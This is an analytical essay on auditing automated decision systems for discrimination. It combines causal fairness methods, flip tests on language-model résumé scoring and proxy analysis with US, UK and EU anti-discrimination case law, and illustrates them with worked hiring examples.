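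Language models complicate this because many can give different answers to the same input. Parviainen considers testing such systems highly complicated, if not impossible, for this reason. That seems too pessimistic, because an auditor can compare rates over many runs. If a model recommends an applicant about 60 per cent of the time, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points with 100 runs of each version, and about 4 with 1,000 runs of each.

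Changing a name to signal a different race can also change the age, class or religion it suggests. Some philosophers doubt that changing a signal of race amounts to changing race.

### Flip-test results

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five language models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' identities at random, so the groups had equal qualifications on average. The models gave higher scores to women than to comparable men, but lower scores to Black men. At a given cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

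Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the surrounding instructions can change the result. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and openly available ones. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. Under *Ames*, these differences matter as much legally as differences favouring white applicants or men. An auditor should therefore test a system with the instructions the employer actually uses. A result for one version of a model also may not hold for its replacement.

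In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) audits individual decisions by resetting a person's protected attributes to the values of the advantaged groups and scoring the case again. Barach tested the method on the Adult census data, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful application. On average, the original score was 7.5 points above the reset score for the advantaged group and 8.0 points below it for the disadvantaged group.

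These averages combine the effects of sex, race and an age marker because the method resets all three together, whereas a claimant has to connect the treatment to a particular protected attribute. The positive average is also puzzling, because the score of someone who already has all the advantaged values should not change. It can arise only if the reset lowers some people's scores, perhaps by changing their age group. An auditor investigating a sex discrimination claim should therefore start by changing sex alone.

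Barach also compared two ways of finding the decisions that flipping a protected attribute would reverse. The first measured the share of a score that came from protected attributes. It did worse than guessing because it picked out people far below the cut-off, whom the system would have rejected anyway. The second measured how much the flip changed the score, and did much better, at 0.963 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This high figure is unsurprising, since Barach defines a reversed decision by the same pair of scores. The distinction between a reversed decision and a changed score is still useful in law, because a reversal is evidence of but-for causation, while a score change that leaves the decision the same shows only that the attribute contributed.

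### The Fairness Cookbook

Flip tests require access to the system, whereas Plečko and Bareinboim's Fairness Cookbook is a procedure for looking for discrimination in records of past decisions. The analyst first sorts the variables into the four sets of the standard fairness model, then estimates the direct effect for the disadvantaged group, averaging the estimates from the two orders of change when they differ. If the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero, the analyst treats this as evidence of disparate treatment. If it includes zero, the analyst repeats the test within groups defined by confounders such as age, in case opposite effects have cancelled out. Finally, the analyst tests the indirect and spurious effects that business necessity does not cover, and treats any that differ from zero as evidence of disparate impact.

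Their main example uses 2018 US census survey data on government employees, among whom men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The confounders are age, race and nationality. The mediators are family status, education and details of the person's work. *Census Dataset Analysis*, a rerun in code that accompanies the 2024 version, gives similar figures for 20,000 records:

| Part of the pay gap | Original example | Rerun |
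|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | $9,980 ± $1,049 | $10,891 ± $443 |
| Effect through mediators | $5,126 ± $778 | $5,190 ± $342 |
| Spurious effect | −$1,675 ± $955 | −$1,027 ± $435 |
| Total | about $14,000 | $15,054 |

The negative spurious effect means that differences in age, race and nationality slightly narrow the gap. The 2022 preprint mislabels the $5,126 as a second direct effect and cites it as further evidence of disparate treatment. In the rerun, the corresponding figure is correctly labeled as indirect and treated as evidence of disparate impact.

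Plečko and Bareinboim read the direct effect of $9,980 as evidence that women suffered disparate treatment. *Distributional Random Forests* (2020), which uses pay data from the same survey, states the assumption behind such a reading. The calculation gives what women would have earned if employers had treated them as men when setting pay, with the women's occupations and other characteristics unchanged. The result is correct only if the data include every other route from sex to pay.

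The rerun of the census data includes nine mediators: marital status, family size, children, education, English ability, hours, weeks worked, occupation and industry. It omits pay grade, length of service and performance. Suppose that, within the same occupations, 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women held a senior grade worth an extra $30,000. Grade would then account for $6,000 of the gap, and the estimated direct effect would include all of it. If men had won those grades through biased promotions, the $6,000 would still reflect discrimination, but in promotion rather than in setting pay for a given grade. A larger sample would not solve this problem, because the margin of $1,049 covers only sampling error.

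The records also do not identify the employer. A Title VII claimant sues a particular employer over its own decisions, but the census estimate combines salaries from several industries. A large unexplained gap within one organisation would be better evidence, and a court could consider it in a class claim when deciding whether the organisation intended to discriminate.

The estimate of the direct effect is more reliable when the decision-maker is a model whose inputs the analyst knows. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) trained such a model on the census data and found a large direct effect favouring men, which it called a violation of the disparate treatment doctrine. If the data omit pay grade, the model may use sex as a stand-in for it. The direct effect on historical salaries could then be an artefact of the omission, but the direct effect on the model's predictions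 is real, because the model changes its prediction when sex changes.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) describes a hypothetical government department that uses the same data to decide who receives a bonus. The department predicts which employees should earn more than $50,000. The analysis separates the direct effect of sex already present in salaries from the part added when the system turns a probability into a yes-or-no decision. Investigators require the department to remove only the added part. This would stop the system from amplifying the earlier disparity, but sex could still directly affect who receives a bonus. Neither treatment doctrine has a general exception for an employer that repeats a past pattern.

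The Cookbook can also miss disparate treatment. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.*, which the Supreme Court discusses in *Bostock*, a company refused to hire women with young children but hired men with young children. The company violated Title VII even though it favoured women over men overall. Suppose a company hires 40 per cent of men, no mothers of young children and 50 per cent of other women. If a fifth of each sex has young children, it also hires 40 per cent of women overall, and the average direct effect is zero. The Cookbook's subgroup test may not reveal the problem, because it divides people by confounders, and having children is a mediator. A flip test on individual applications from mothers would reveal it.

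### Intent and the direct path

A direct effect can exist without the intent that US law generally requires for disparate treatment. In Plečko and Bareinboim's salary example, an executive pays men more for equal performance because of subconscious bias. The causal graph would be the same if the executive had acted deliberately. Similarly, an employer might buy a language model that marks down applicants with women's names and never test it. A flip test would reveal the direct effect, but a US claimant would still need evidence of the employer's intent.

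Learning the test result could change the employer's legal position. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, the department required women to pay more into its pension fund because women tend to live longer. The Supreme Court found a violation; the department had a statistical reason, but it knowingly applied a rule based on sex. A company that learns its software deducts points from women and keeps using it is in a similar position, although the company did not write the rule.

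In the EU, the main difficulty is proof, not intent. Carter (2024) argues in *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates* that machine learning is too opaque for claimants to establish even an initial case of direct discrimination. Parviainen is more optimistic, arguing that courts could let applicants shift the burden of proof without detailed knowledge of the system. A regulator's flip test could supply some of the missing evidence, provided the signal it changes clearly represents the protected attribute.

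Intentional discrimination can also occur without any direct effect in the code. Suppose a manager at the warehouse company wants fewer women and so increases the model's penalty for employment gaps. The model has no field for sex, so adding one and flipping it would change nothing. The Cookbook would assign the resulting disparity to an indirect path and test it as disparate impact, which business necessity can justify. Under US law, however, this is disparate treatment, and business necessity is no defence. The syllabus to *Bostock* notes that an employer who intentionally bases hiring on sex violates Title VII regardless of what he knows about individual applicants. EU courts can treat the use of some neutral inputs as direct discrimination even without such a motive.

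To represent the manager's intent, an analyst would need a causal graph of how the company chose its rule. The relevant counterfactual question is whether the manager would have set the same penalty if employment gaps had been as common among men as among women. The manager's emails, earlier versions of the model and the developers' notes on why they changed it might answer this question, but applicants' records cannot.

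## Disparate impact and the effect of a practice

Under Plečko and Bareinboim's translation, the indirect and spurious effects count as disparate impact unless business necessity covers them. In the hiring example, these effects make up 13 of the 18 points. If the employer can defend the skills test as a business necessity, only the remaining 7 points, from career gaps and region, count as disparate impact.

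*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* applies this translation to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The analysis assumes a court that accepts differences arising from age and sex but not from a defendant's criminal record or charge. The effect of race through record and charge made non-white defendants 7.7 percentage points more likely to be predicted to reoffend, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. The paper concludes from this that the predictions violate the disparate impact doctrine.

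A claimant could not win with that figure alone. It estimates how much race influences the prediction through the record, but a claimant has to show that one of the defendant's practices disadvantages the group. The figure also combines several inputs, so it doesn't show which one is responsible or what the predictions would be without it. Plečko and Bareinboim note that US claimants often have to prove a causal connection between the challenged practice and the disparity. Their decomposition instead treats the protected attribute as the cause.

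### The duty to identify a practice

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015) concerned federal tax credits that Texas distributed to developers of low-income housing. A non-profit organisation alleged that the state's housing department had kept Dallas segregated by approving too many credits in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in mostly white suburbs. The department had approved credits for 49.7 per cent of the proposed non-elderly units in areas where less than 10 per cent of residents were white, and for 37.4 per cent in areas where at least 90 per cent were white. The trial court accepted these statistics as a prima facie case and ruled for the organisation.

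The Supreme Court held five to four that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. But a claim based on a statistical disparity fails if the claimant cannot point to a policy of the defendant that causes the disparity. The Court called this a "robust causality requirement". It wanted to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create, and feared that defendants would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued. It added that a developer's single decision about where to build may not be a policy.

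The Texas department also argued that federal law required it to favour low-income areas, and that if this left it little discretion, it had not caused the pattern and the court should dismiss the case. If, for example, the federal criteria alone would have produced a 10-point difference in approval rates, the department's own choices would have caused only 2.3 of the 12.3 points in the statistics. The department won when the case returned to the trial court, because the organisation had challenged the use of discretion in general and had not isolated a specific practice.

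Title VII requires a claimant to identify a particular employment practice, unless the elements of the decision process cannot be separated. In an automated system, the practice might be the use of one input, the weight on that input, the outcome the model predicts, the cut-off, or the whole score. These elements are often easier to separate than those of a human interviewer's decision, because an auditor can switch one off and run the software again. If a model combines hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can separate, a claimant has a good argument for challenging the score as a whole.

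A single element of a selection process can be unlawful even when the overall result favours the protected group. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written test. About 54 per cent of Black candidates passed, compared with 80 per cent of white candidates. The agency then promoted 23 per cent of all Black candidates and 14 per cent of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the favourable final figures were no defence to a claim by Black candidates who had failed the test. An auditor who checked only the total disparity, or only the total effect of race, would have found no disadvantage to Black candidates.

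### The four-fifths rule

A practice must also cause a large enough disparity. In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted guidelines on employee selection that contain a rough test for this, known as the four-fifths rule. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80 per cent of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the hiring example, the rate for group 1 is 29/47, or 62 per cent, of the rate for group 0.

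The four-fifths rule is a guide to enforcement and does not bind courts, which often rely on tests of statistical significance. The guidelines also recognise that a selection rate below the four-fifths threshold may not show adverse impact, and that one above it may. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 60 per cent, but the difference could easily arise by chance. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 96 per cent, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and a court would have to decide whether two percentage points matter in practice.

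The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A system that selects benefit claims for investigation might flag 2 per cent of one group and 4 per cent of another. The second group is twice as likely to be investigated, but if the auditor counts the people who are not flagged, the rates are 98 and 96 per cent, and their ratio of about 0.98 is well above the threshold.

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement, but private claimants and their experts can still use the ratio. However, it measures only the size of a disparity. In the hiring example, removing the penalty for career gaps would raise the ratio from 62 to 69 per cent. Both figures fail the four-fifths test, so the test alone would not show that the penalty had contributed to the disparity.

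### Unexplained disadvantage in *Essop*

A claimant may be able to identify the practice that disadvantages a group without knowing why it does so, as in the UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017). The Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test before they could seek promotion to certain grades. According to the judgment, reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017), the pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3 per cent of the rate for white candidates, and the rate for candidates aged 35 or older was 37.4 per cent of the rate for younger ones. Differences this large would occur by chance about once in a thousand times, but nobody could explain them.

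The Home Office argued that the 49 claimants had to prove the reason for the lower pass rates, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, said that no version of the statutory definition had ever required an explanation. Women hold lower chess grades than men on average, and there is no accepted reason for this, but an employer who required a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage.

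She also said that the causal link in direct discrimination runs from the protected characteristic to the treatment, while in indirect discrimination it runs from the rule to the disadvantage. The rule always works together with a background fact, such as a difference in average height or in responsibility for childcare. The rule and the background fact are both but-for causes, because removing either would remove the disadvantage. The background fact need not be unlawful or under the employer's control.

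The court decided a second appeal at the same time. Mr Naeem, an imam, was a prison chaplain whose pay rose with length of service. Before 2002, the Prison Service did not employ Muslim chaplains on salaries because it believed there were too few Muslim prisoners. In 2011, Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811. A Muslim and a Christian chaplain who had started on the same day and had the same appraisal record earned the same.

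The Court of Appeal had rejected the claim because the later start dates did not reflect anything peculiar to Muslims. Lady Hale replied that one could say the same of almost any background fact, since nothing peculiar to womanhood makes women take on more childcare. She also rejected an appeal tribunal's proposal to compare only chaplains employed since 2002, because the comparison should include everyone the rule affects. Mr Naeem still lost, because the employment tribunal had found the scheme justified during the Prison Service's move to a shorter pay scale.

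Choosing a comparison group corresponds directly to choosing which variables to hold constant in a causal analysis. Start date is a mediator between religion and pay, and holding it constant would have removed the whole pay gap. The Supreme Court refused to hold it constant because pay by length of service was the practice under challenge. An auditor who controls for career gaps when assessing a penalty for career gaps makes the mistake that Lady Hale corrected.

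### "Particular disadvantage" in EU law

The Equality Act that the court applied in *Essop* implements the EU directives, and Lady Hale read the two together. The Court of Justice agrees with her on several points. *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78* (Tobler, 2022) reviews its judgments and finds no fixed threshold for a "particular disadvantage". In *Nikolova*, a case about electricity meters in a mainly Roma district, the Court of Justice held that the inequality need not be serious or obvious. In a 2020 pensions case, it said national courts should consider all the workers subject to the rule and compare the proportions of men and women the rule affects. This matches the comparison group in Mr Naeem's case.

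Older case law was stricter about the size of the disparity. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that only employees with two years' service could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met the condition. The Court of Justice doubted that this difference was considerable enough, but added that a smaller disparity could count if it was persistent and relatively constant. The women's rate was 89 per cent of the men's, so it would also have passed the US four-fifths rule.

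EU law also covers rules that have not yet harmed anyone, because the directives refer to a practice that "would put" a group at a disadvantage. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, infer that an auditor can assess indirect discrimination before a system is deployed. They also stress that a statistical disparity is not itself discrimination. It may still be enough to shift the burden of proof to the respondent.

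The Court of Justice is stricter than *Essop* about the connection with the protected attribute. In *Horgan and Keegan*, Ireland had cut the starting pay of teachers recruited from 2011 onwards. About 70 per cent of those who began in 2011 were 25 or younger, while the teachers already in post were older. The Court found no indirect age discrimination. It considered the date of entry "manifestly unconnected" to age, since the average age at recruitment had been the same before 2011.

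Mr Naeem's claim also depended on a start date, and the UK court found a disadvantage. The outcomes may differ because the newly recruited teachers will grow older, so the same pay rule will later disadvantage an older group, whereas a chaplain's religion does not change with time served. All four judgments that Tobler cites as examples of a missing link concern age. None required a claimant to explain a proven gap, so they do not contradict the main holding in *Essop*. But they leave a respondent in the EU free to argue that the criterion is unrelated to the protected attribute, an argument that the UK court largely ruled out.

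In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that this flexibility is deliberate and that no single statistic can capture the EU concept. They propose conditional demographic disparity as a consistent starting point for evidence. This measure compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, within categories of similar applicants. In the hiring example, before any categories are applied, group 1 makes up 57 per cent of the rejected applicants and 38 per cent of the selected ones. Choosing the categories is the difficult part. The measure would find no disparity among chaplains with the same start date, and Grazioso and colleagues warn that conditioning on a stand-in for the protected attribute can hide a disparity.

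### The difference between two gaps

The causal link that these courts look for can be written as a difference between two gaps. One is the gap under the present rule, and the other is the gap that would remain if the decision-maker dropped the challenged criterion:

effect of the practice = (gap under the present rule) − (gap without the criterion)

If the employer in the hiring example stopped penalising career gaps, the selection rate would rise from 47 to 49 per cent in group 0 and from 29 to 34 per cent in group 1:

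effect of the penalty = (0.47 − 0.29) − (0.49 − 0.34) = 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.03

The same calculation works for each of the neutral criteria:

| Formula | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap | Effect of the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present formula | 47% | 29% | 18 points | |
| No penalty for career gaps | 49% | 34% | 15 points | 3 points |
| No penalty for region | 49% | 35% | 14 points | 4 points |
| No credit for the skills test | 26% | 14% | 12 points | 6 points |

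An auditor obtains these figures by intervening on the software, not the applicants. The auditor sets one weight to zero, reruns the system on the applications it has already scored, and compares the selection rates. In an additive formula, the result is the weight multiplied by the difference between the groups' shares, whatever the reason for that difference. The auditor therefore does not need to claim that belonging to group 1 causes career gaps, just as the claimants in *Essop* did not have to explain their results.

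The figures for career gaps, region and the test match the parts of the gap calculated earlier only because the formula is additive. In the earlier variant, where the employer penalised career gaps only in group 1, the effect through career gaps was 0 or 3 points, depending on the order of the steps. Removing the penalty would cut the gap from 20 to 15 points, so the effect of the practice is 5 points. A path-specific effect and the effect of a practice can therefore differ even when both concern the same input. A penalty applied to only one group would also be disparate treatment.

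If an employer abolished a simple pass-or-fail requirement, nobody would fail it, so there would be no gap in pass rates at that stage. The difference in pass rates is therefore the whole effect of the requirement, which is why the court in *Essop* could work from pass rates alone. In *Inclusive Communities*, approval rates alone could not show the effect of the department's policy, because federal law might have produced much of the gap without it.

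How the employer uses an input therefore matters as much as the input itself. If the employer rejected everyone with a career gap at the outset, 80 per cent of group 0 and 50 per cent of group 1 would pass that stage, a difference of 30 percentage points. When it instead deducts 10 points for a career gap within a larger formula, the same information adds only 3 points to the final gap between the groups.

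An auditor can also apply the method to an individual. Suppose the warehouse company's model deducts 10 points for a gap in employment and the cut-off is 60. Without the deduction, a woman with a career gap who scored 55 would have scored 65 and passed, while another who scored 40 would have scored 50 and still failed. Lady Hale allowed employers to show that a rule had not harmed a particular claimant, for example because he failed the test by not turning up. The company could make a similar argument about the second woman, but not about the first.

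### Places, retraining and the baseline

Dropping a criterion usually changes more than one thing. The present formula selects 38 per cent of all applicants, and without the career-gap penalty it would select 41.5 per cent. If the employer cannot offer more places, it has to turn some of those people away, and the method affects the result:

| Way of keeping to 38 per cent | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap | Effect of the penalty |
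|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower every applicant's chance by 3.5 points | 45.5% | 30.5% | 15 points | 3 points |
| Lottery among those selected | 44.9% | 31.1% | 13.7 points | 4.3 points |

When a system selects the top-scoring applicants, the auditor has to rank everyone again without a penalty to measure its effect, which depends on which applicants are close to the cut-off. If the number of places is fixed, removing the penalty also means that some applicants who would have been selected lose their places to others.

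Retraining can cancel the change entirely. Suppose the employer's formula is a linear regression trained on its own past decisions. Setting the weight on career gaps to zero cuts the gap between the groups to 15 points, as before. If the employer instead deletes the career-gap column and retrains, the regression reproduces each group's average in the training data because it still has group membership as an input. The deduction for belonging to group 1 grows from 5 points to 8, and the gap returns to 18. A model without a field for group membership can partly restore the gap by putting more weight on inputs that differ between the groups, such as region.

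Both results are correct, but they measure different effects. The 3 points are the effect of the penalty in the system that rejected the claimant, while the zero is the effect of having supplied career-gap data to the training process. A claim about past rejections should use the 3 points, because the employer used that version of the formula. A regulator deciding what the employer should change needs the retrained figure, because it shows that deleting the column and retraining would not reduce the disparity.

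The baseline matters most when the claimant challenges the whole score. The formula causes the entire 18-point gap if the baseline is a lottery, which on average selects both groups at the same rate, but it reduces the gap by 4 points if the baseline is the human recruiters who previously produced a 22-point gap. An employer may want to defend its software by comparing it with the recruiters, but neither Title VII nor the EU directives provide a defence that the previous practice was worse.

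Rerunning the software also misses people who never applied. If the employer advertises that it wants an unbroken career history, people with gaps may not apply, and the penalty will then look less harmful than it is.

### Gaps that come from a confounder

Region accounts for 4 points of the hiring gap, although belonging to a group does not cause anyone to live in a particular region. Binkyte and colleagues hold that a gap that arises this way should not count as discrimination, because changing a person's group would not change their address or the decision.

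The Business Necessity Cookbook, the procedure in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, counts the same 4 points unless business necessity covers region. Plečko and Bareinboim reason that a variable correlated with the attribute may act as a proxy for it, whatever produced the correlation, so whether the correlation is acceptable depends on the variable.

A court following *Essop* would probably accept the 4 points as prima facie evidence of disadvantage. The employer penalises people who live in the region, the penalty falls on 60 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 0, and removing it narrows the gap. The employer would then have to justify the penalty. The Dutch equality body took this approach to postcodes in the *Dazure* case, without first asking whether ethnicity had caused anyone to live where they did.

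This fits the doctrine's purpose better than excluding confounded gaps does. Whether the attribute is a cause matters for direct discrimination, but disparate impact concerns rules the employer could change, such as the region penalty. Excluding a confounded gap is sound when none of the employer's practices produces it. For example, if few members of group 1 apply for reasons unrelated to the employer, its workforce will be unbalanced, and removing criteria from the formula may not correct that.

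The exclusion also makes the result depend on a causal arrow that is hard to verify. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of an employer suspected of political bias. In one version, they assume that political belief influences where a person lives, which makes address a mediator, and they call the resulting disparity unjustifiable. Yet the employer uses address in the same way whether political belief influences address or wealth influences both. Binkyte and colleagues add that unmeasured confounders are unlikely for sex or race, because little comes before either in a person's life, but a long shared history can still link race to neighbourhood.

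US appeal courts have disagreed about a similar problem since *Inclusive Communities*. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a Virginia landlord required every adult tenant to prove lawful residence in the country. Latinos were ten times as likely as other people to be unable to comply, and the Fourth Circuit accepted this as evidence that the policy caused a disparate impact, even though the landlord had no influence on anyone's immigration status.

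The Fifth Circuit was more demanding in *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property* (2019), which concerned landlords who refused tenants with housing vouchers. Most voucher holders in the area were Black, but the court upheld the dismissal of the claim, partly because the complaint did not show how the racial composition of Dallas had changed since the landlords adopted their policy. Comparing whom a rule excludes may therefore be enough in Virginia, but an auditor in Texas should also estimate how housing patterns would differ without the rule.

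## Proxies for a protected attribute

An employer's rule that penalises residents of a particular region is neutral on its face, but a court might decide that region stands in for a protected attribute. The employer could then face a claim of disparate treatment or direct discrimination, and in the EU it would usually not be allowed to justify the penalty. Writers on algorithms call this proxy discrimination, but they use the phrase in at least three ways.

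### Three meanings of proxy discrimination

The oldest meaning concerns motive, as when a bank redlines a district because of the race of its residents. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, note that US writers originally used the term for deliberate substitutions of this kind. To draw redlining as a causal graph, an analyst has to include the bank's choice of rule:

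race of the district's residents → bank's choice of rule → decision

In 2019 the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a definition that does not depend on motive. On their view, an input is a proxy if it predicts an outcome because of its link to a protected attribute that itself affects the outcome. Women tend to drive more safely than men and make fewer insurance claims. An insurer that cannot measure careful driving might find that part-time workers make fewer claims, because more of them are women:

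claims ← careful driving ← sex → part-time work → premium

Prince and Schwarcz do not count an input as a proxy merely because it correlates with the protected attribute. Suppose that education widens people's vocabulary and also makes them less likely to be religious. A hiring model that rewards a wide vocabulary would disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary would predict ability because it reflects education, not because it correlates with religion.

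The computer scientist Niki Kilbertus and colleagues defined a proxy in 2017 as a descendant of the protected attribute, meaning a variable that the attribute influences directly or through other variables. The analyst chooses which descendants to label as proxies. A model discriminates if setting a proxy to a different value would change the prediction:

protected attribute → proxy → decision

An attribute can also affect a prediction through other inputs. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model for software jobs that gives great weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. Because computer science students start programming earlier, changing an applicant's degree subject would also change their years of experience. The model could therefore discriminate through degree subject while giving it almost no direct weight.

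The definitions can disagree about a single case. Suppose a bank uses applicants' district to predict repayment. A long shared history links race and district, employers underpay Black workers, and low pay leads to missed payments. The district itself makes no difference to repayment, and the bank uses it only because it improves the predictions. Prince and Schwarcz's definition covers this case, because district predicts repayment only through race. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition does not, because race does not influence address in this graph. Nor is it redlining, since nobody chose the district in order to exclude anyone. Each of the following cases meets exactly one definition:

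| Case | Someone chose the input to exclude a group | The input predicts only through the attribute | The attribute influences the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank uses district because it improves predictions | No | Yes | No |
| A manager avoids a district that predicts nothing, to keep Black customers out | Yes | No | No |
| An employer penalises career gaps because skills fade during them, and women have more gaps | No | No | Yes |

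In US law, the manager's choice is disparate treatment. The other two cases would normally fall under disparate impact. Prince and Schwarcz classify proxy discrimination as a form of disparate impact.

### Deleting the protected attribute

An employer might hope to avoid the problem by deleting the field for group membership. Other inputs can partly replace that field, and the hiring example shows by how much. Suppose that a model is trained to predict only the employer's 5-point deduction for group 1, and that region is its sole input. Three-quarters of the applicants who live in the region belong to group 1, so the average deduction there is 3.75 points. Outside the region a third of applicants belong to group 1, and the average is 1.67 points. The model will predict these two averages. Since 60 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 0 live in the region, the average predicted deductions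 are:

group 1: 0.6 × 3.75 + 0.4 × 1.67 = 2.92 points

group 0: 0.2 × 3.75 + 0.8 × 1.67 = 2.08 points

The model does not take group membership as an input, yet it deducts about 0.8 points more from group 1. This is one sixth of the original 5 points, and the fraction equals the square of the correlation between region and group membership. An input that matched group membership perfectly would preserve the full 5-point deduction.

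Additional inputs can recover more. Suppose the employer deletes the group field and fits a new linear regression to its past decisions, using the skills test, career gaps and region. If these three inputs are unrelated to each other within each group, the weights change as follows:

| Input | Old weight | New weight | Share of old gap | Share of new gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills test | +30 | +30.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
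| Career gap | −10 | −11.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Region | −10 | −11.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Group 1 | −5 | none | 5.0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 18.0 | 14.3 |

If the employer had stopped deducting the 5 points and kept the other weights the same, the gap would have fallen to 13 points. Retraining restores 1.3 points, about a quarter of the deduction. With more detailed data, such as names, schools and the wording of a CV, a model might identify group membership almost perfectly and restore nearly all of the deduction. Weerts and colleagues give the general reason, which is that if an outcome is associated with a protected attribute, any model that predicts it accurately enough will reproduce the association.

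A flip test would miss the restored part, because the new model has no group field to flip. An auditor who knows each applicant's group can find it by putting group membership back into the regression. The penalty for region then falls from 11.8 points to 10. The 10 points are the employer's own penalty for living in the region, and the other 1.8 come only from region standing in for group membership. Prince and Schwarcz's definition covers those 1.8 points, but Kilbertus and colleagues' does not, because group membership does not influence region in this example.

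### Proxy capacity and proxy use

Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity from proxy use, which all these definitions combine. Proxy capacity is how well someone could infer the protected attribute from an input. Proxy use is how much the input affects the model's output. Shoe size has considerable proxy capacity for sex, but a hiring model that gives it no weight does not use it as a proxy. Software could probably infer skin colour from a collection of photographs, but not every face recognition system trained on them uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

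Weerts and colleagues turn this distinction into a two-part test for one kind of direct discrimination in EU law, which they call inherent discrimination. The claimant must show that a criterion has an "inextricable link" to a protected attribute and that the model applied the criterion in a way that led to worse treatment. They suggest that the criterion need not be the main cause of the outcome but should have had a significant influence on it, which is the standard UK courts use. If the claimant shows both, the decision-maker generally cannot justify the treatment. If the claimant cannot show both, the model may still discriminate directly in another way, for instance because a manager's prejudice shaped it.

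Weerts and colleagues illustrate proxy capacity with the Adult census data, which cover 48,842 people. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are unrelated. The strongest candidate proxy for sex was a person's relationship to the head of the household, at 0.271. The strongest for race was native country, at 0.094. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but their counts give 0.271 only in units where the maximum for sex in these data is about 0.64. The link between relationship and sex is therefore stronger than 0.271 would suggest on a scale from 0 to 1.

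Even on the right scale, an average across the relationship variable hides the categories that matter in law. Most of its six categories, such as "unmarried", include many people of both sexes. But 19,715 of the 19,716 people in the "husband" category are men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 in the "wife" category are women. These two categories cover 45 per cent of the records. The causal explanation is also obvious, because a wife would be in a different category but for her sex. Weerts and colleagues conclude that both categories are almost certainly inextricably linked to sex.

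Native country is a weaker candidate for a proxy in law. Everyone in the data whose native country is Laos is recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but there are only 23 of them. It is also unclear whether they would have come from another country but for their race. The Court of Justice has refused to infer ethnic origin from country of birth alone.

Several inputs can together form a proxy even if none is one alone. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither the school nor the year of graduation reveals an applicant's sex, but the two together do for anyone who left before the change. To find such combinations, an auditor can train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the inputs. It should be able to detect the same kinds of pattern as the model under audit, because a linear regression would miss combinations that a neural network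 can use. An auditor who tests 1,000 combinations unrelated to the protected attribute at the usual 5 per cent significance level should also expect about 50 to look like proxies by chance.

Proxy use is easier to test when the proxy is a single field, because the auditor can run a flip test on that field. Such a test could show, for example, that a model downgrades CVs containing the word "women's". Photographs are much harder to test, because the auditor would need pictures that differ only in skin colour.

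### The inextricable link in European case law

The clearest cases involve criteria that only one group can meet. In *Dekker* (1990), an employer refused to hire a pregnant woman, and the Court of Justice found direct sex discrimination because only women could be refused work for that reason. It did not matter that most female applicants were not pregnant. *Maruko* (2008) concerned a German pension scheme that paid survivors' pensions to spouses but not to registered partners, at a time when same-sex couples could not marry. The Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination based on sexual orientation if the German court found that spouses and registered partners were in a comparable situation.

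UK judges have developed a stricter formula from *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). A council let people who had reached state pension age swim free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay and a woman of 61 did not. The House of Lords found direct discrimination although the rule never mentioned sex. Later courts have asked whether a criterion "exactly corresponds" to the protected attribute. Not every member of the group has to suffer, but everyone who suffers has to belong to the group:

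P(member of the protected group | disadvantaged by the criterion) = 1

In the hiring example, the corresponding figure for region is 0.75, because a quarter of the people who lose points for their region belong to group 0. A UK court would therefore treat the region penalty as indirect discrimination, unless there was evidence that the employer had chosen it because of group membership. The formula measures only the share of people in a category who belong to the protected group, so the "wife" category can qualify even though most women in the Adult data are not in it.

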